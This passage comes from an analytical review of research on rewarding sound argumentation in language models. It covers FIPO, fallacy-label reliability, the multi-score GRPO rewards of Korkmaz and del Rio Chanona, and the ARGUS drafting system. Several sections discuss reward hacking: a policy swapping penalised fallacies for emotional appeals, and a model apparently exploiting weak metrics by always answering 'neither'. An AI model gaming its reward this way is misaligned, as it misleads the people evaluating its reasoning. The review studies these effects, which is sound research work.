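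Appeals to emotion increased on both sets of topics. The policy may be using them to support conclusions it can no longer support by generalising from one case, because these weights penalise emotional appeals less. If an argument generator learned to drop the line about Mill Road's drivers and add another detail about Anna's mother, it would avoid the most heavily weighted fallacy without giving any better reason for the lower limit. The added emotion could also make the remaining errors harder to find, since *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) reports that emotional framing by AI makes people worse at detecting fallacies.

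However, the counts are too small to establish this. If FIPO had no effect on appeals to emotion, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 10 would occur about 18% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 7 to 12 about 36% of the time. Mistral's appeals to emotion also rose from 5 to 12. Adding the two models' counts on the ExplaGraphs topics gives 9 before and 22 after, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. But the models wrote about the same topics, so their counts aren't fully independent.

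Even if the rise is real, the classification loss may not be the cause. On new topics, Llama-2 produced 13 appeals to emotion after CPO alone, 13 after PPO and 16 after DPO, compared with 12 after FIPO.

The labelling method could also make it look as if one fallacy had replaced another. GPT-4 gave each argument at most one label. The argument about Anna contains both a faulty generalisation and an emotional appeal, and GPT-4 might have labelled it a faulty generalisation. If training removed only the generalisation, the label could change to "appeal to emotion" even though the emotional content had not changed. To distinguish this from real substitution, a grader would have to mark every fallacy in each argument.

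### What the fallacy rate measures

People compared Llama-2's arguments before and after FIPO. They preferred the FIPO version in 46% of cases and the earlier version in 23%, and called the rest ties. CPO won slightly more often (50.3%) but lost far more often (40.3%). This suggests that FIPO did not reduce general quality when it lowered the fallacy rate. But raters were told to choose the argument that most clearly addressed the topic and stance. Nobody measured whether the arguments changed readers' minds, so their soundness can't be compared at equal persuasiveness.

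The fallacy rate depends on GPT-4's labels. Mouchel and colleagues showed these labels to crowd workers to check them, and a majority agreed with 95.5%. That figure probably overstates how clear the labels are, because the workers saw GPT-4's answer before giving their own. When three workers classified each of 200 arguments themselves, at least two chose the same category for only 47%. The researchers also labelled 200 arguments and found more fallacies of relevance than GPT-4 did.

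Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, identify a more specific weakness in fallacy detectors. Many fallacies are bad versions of legitimate patterns of reasoning. An argument about the climate can reasonably cite a climatologist, but the same argument is fallacious if it cites a talk-show host. A detector may recognise the appeal to authority without checking whether the authority is qualified.

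The usual tests seldom reveal this, because their sound examples rarely use the same patterns as their fallacies. Two annotators found only 3 such examples among the 183 they sampled from four benchmarks. Singh and colleagues therefore used a language model to write sound arguments with those patterns. One classifier wrongly flagged 58.9% of these new arguments as fallacies, compared with 16.6% of the sound examples in one benchmark.

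To test whether the new arguments were simply harder, the researchers also generated sound arguments on the same topics that used a different pattern. The classifier gave these the original fallacy's label only 0.4% of the time. It usually named the fallacy that corresponded to their own pattern, which suggests it had learned to recognise patterns but not to judge whether an argument used them properly. Three language models that had not been trained on the benchmarks showed the same tendency. In *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Singh (2026) also reports that detectors often flag valid reasoning because of superficial features, and proposes training them on pairs of valid and fallacious arguments that differ as little as possible.

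If GPT-4 has this weakness, a policy can lower its fallacy rate by avoiding certain patterns even where they would be sound. It might stop generating arguments from examples, for instance, including reasonable ones such as inferring that a crossing is dangerous from nine collisions there. Some of the 82 generalisations that FIPO removed may also have been sound.

In the training pairs of Mouchel and colleagues, ChatGPT wrote every fallacious argument and none of the sound ones. Their fallacy classifier was more than 95% accurate, but it could have achieved this partly by recognising ChatGPT's style. A policy trained on the same pairs could also learn to avoid that style. Neither the training nor the tests checked facts, so even a perfect fallacy detector would have measured only part of soundness.

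### Rewarding grounded reasoning

Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona (2025), in *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic*, trained models with a reward that has several separate terms related to soundness. Their models learned to find claims in grant proposals, judge evidence for scientific claims, summarise reviews and write replies to peer reviewers. The researchers first trained two Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on examples that included written reasoning. They then used GRPO with the reward

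reward = (weighted sum of four scores) × gate.

The scores were:

- correctness, which for a rebuttal means its overlap with a human-written reply;
- faithfulness, which uses a model of logical inference to test whether the source, the reasoning and the answer are consistent with one another;
- attribution, the share of the reasoning that is traceable to the source;
- format, which rewards the required structure.

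Of these scores, faithfulness is the closest to cogency because it concerns whether a conclusion follows from the material offered to support it. None of them measures persuasion.

The gate depends on the length of the reasoning and its coverage of the source:

gate = σ(0.2 × [length − τ]) × σ(8 × coverage),

where τ is a target length and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The first factor is 0.5 at the target length, 0.12 if the reasoning is ten units shorter and 0.88 if it is ten units longer. The second factor is close to 1 when coverage is high but never drops below 0.5, so long reasoning that ignores the source still keeps about half of its reward. Unlike the soundness gates described earlier, this one doesn't test whether the reasoning is any good. Long reasoning that repeats the source would pass.

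To see what each score contributed, the researchers trained the smaller model with all four and then removed one at a time.

| Reward | Claim detection, accuracy | Evidence detection, accuracy / F1 | Evidence classification, accuracy | Rebuttals, overlap with human replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four scores | 84.75% | 71.0% / 43.2 | 68.75% | 14.75 |
| Without correctness | 61.5% | 51.5% / 22.7 | 7.5% | 7.65 |
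| Without faithfulness | 99.0% | 99.5% / 33.3 | 62.5% | 20.68 |
| Without attribution | 59.0% | 99.5% / 33.3 | 43.0% | 19.54 |
| Without format | 75.5% | 94.5% / 32.4 | 58.5% | 19.68 |

Removing the correctness reward hurt performance the most. In evidence classification, the model has to say whether a passage supports or refutes a claim, so guessing would be right about half the time. Without the correctness reward, the model was right only 7.5% of the time, presumably because it often gave neither answer. Rewards for faithful, well-sourced and well-formatted reasoning could not replace a reward for matching known answers.

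Removing faithfulness from the reward raised scores on several measures. Claim detection rose from 84.75% to 99%, and rebuttals became more like the human ones. Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona suggest that, without the consistency requirement, the model may have exploited weaknesses in the metrics instead of learning to reason. Citing earlier work, they kept faithfulness in their reward because they believe it reduces logical errors.

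Their main evidence for this explanation comes from evidence detection, the task of deciding whether a sentence supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy rose to 99.5%, but F1, which takes account of both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 43.2 to 33.3. "Neither" is the correct answer for 196 of the 200 test sentences, so a model that always answers "neither" is right 98% of the time, but its F1, if averaged over the three answers, is only about 33. The model without the faithfulness score seems to have done roughly this, though its reported accuracy is slightly too high for a model that always answers "neither".

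The fall in F1 therefore depends mainly on four sentences. Removing attribution gave identical figures and removing format gave similar ones, so the fall isn't specific to faithfulness. Another 1-billion-parameter model in the study, apparently trained with all four scores, got the same 99.5% and 33.3, so the faithfulness score evidently did not prevent the shortcut.

A simpler explanation is that faithfulness did not help with these tasks and competed with a score that did. The correctness score for rebuttals is the same overlap measure used in the table. Removing any other score gives correctness a larger share of the reward, and each removal raised overlap by about five or six points, as would normally happen with a weighted sum. The increase doesn't show whether the rebuttals became more or less sound, because overlap only measures use of the same words in the same order as a reference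 text, and a good rebuttal in different words would score badly.

The simpler explanation fits the evidence classification results less well. Removing the faithfulness score lowered accuracy on that task from 68.75% to 62.5%, about what the model would get by always answering "supports" (63%). This is the study's best evidence that the score was useful, and the task requires judging how a claim relates to its evidence. But Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona give no margins of error for these comparisons. The other model apparently trained with all four scores reached 95.5% on claim detection and 47% on evidence classification, so differences between training runs may be as large as the effect of removing a score.

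### Revising drafts without training

*ARGUS* uses separate scores to revise the text instead of updating the model's weights. The system describes the likely beliefs and values of its audience, plans the argument, searches the web for evidence and writes a draft. A language model then scores the draft for persuasiveness, coherence, factual accuracy, appeal to the audience's values and rhetorical balance, and gives it an overall score. If the overall score is too low, the system revises the weakest qualities, for up to two rounds. If a revision doesn't raise the overall score, the system returns the best earlier version. *ARGUS* therefore combines two designs, using separate scores to choose what to revise and a single score to choose which draft to keep.

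The evaluation compared ARGUS with four other ways of prompting the same three models, using 30 prompts from each of three datasets and GPT-5.4 as the judge. The table shows simple averages over the nine combinations of model and dataset, on a scale of 0 to 5.

| Method | Persuasiveness | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ARGUS | 4.08 | 3.70 |
| Plan, then write | 3.85 | 3.46 |
| Write in one step | 3.84 | 3.41 |
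| Write, then criticise and revise (Self-Refine) | 3.58 | 3.54 |
| Two agents debate, then combine their arguments | 3.48 | 3.33 |

ARGUS had the highest accuracy in eight of the nine combinations and the highest persuasiveness in seven. With GPT-5-mini, its lead in accuracy was small, and on one dataset Self-Refine was slightly more accurate (4.08 to 4.03). Reporting the scores separately shows that Self-Refine was on average more accurate but less persuasive than writing in one step, while ARGUS improved on both.

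The separate scores may not explain ARGUS's results. ARGUS searches the web before planning and again for individual parts of the plan, while the descriptions of the other methods mention no search. Retrieved facts could make an argument more accurate and persuasive even if the system never scored its drafts. The researchers tested versions without the audience model, the plan or the revisions, but not one that lacked only the search. Removing the revisions caused the largest drop in overall quality, but that comparison doesn't show how accuracy changed. The researchers also didn't test revisions guided by an overall score alone.

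Results from Mouchel and colleagues roughly indicate what retrieval can do by itself. When they gave Wikipedia passages to the original Llama-2, without any instruction about fallacies, its fallacy rate fell from 55% to 37%. Nearly all of the drop was in circular reasoning, which fell from 29 arguments in 100 to 12, perhaps because a model that has facts to use is less likely to restate its claim as a reason. Faulty generalisations only fell from 13 to 12. Retrieval may therefore supply premises without teaching the model how much they can support.

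The accuracy scores are also open to doubt. GPT-5.4 was asked to judge whether claims were accurate and well supported by evidence, but it was not told to look them up. It could have given higher marks to arguments that cited specific studies, whether or not they described the studies correctly. ARGUS also revised its drafts using almost the same criteria the judge later applied, an advantage the other methods did not have.

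Three students ranked the arguments for 30 prompts and also put ARGUS first. They judged persuasive preference, considering structure and rhetorical technique, and were not asked to check the facts or the reasoning. They agreed with one another only weakly (a rank correlation of 0.24).

According to the paper, ARGUS can still make inaccurate claims despite its searches. The worst failures occur when the prompt assigns a position that contradicts the empirical consensus, because revision can't supply evidence that doesn't exist.
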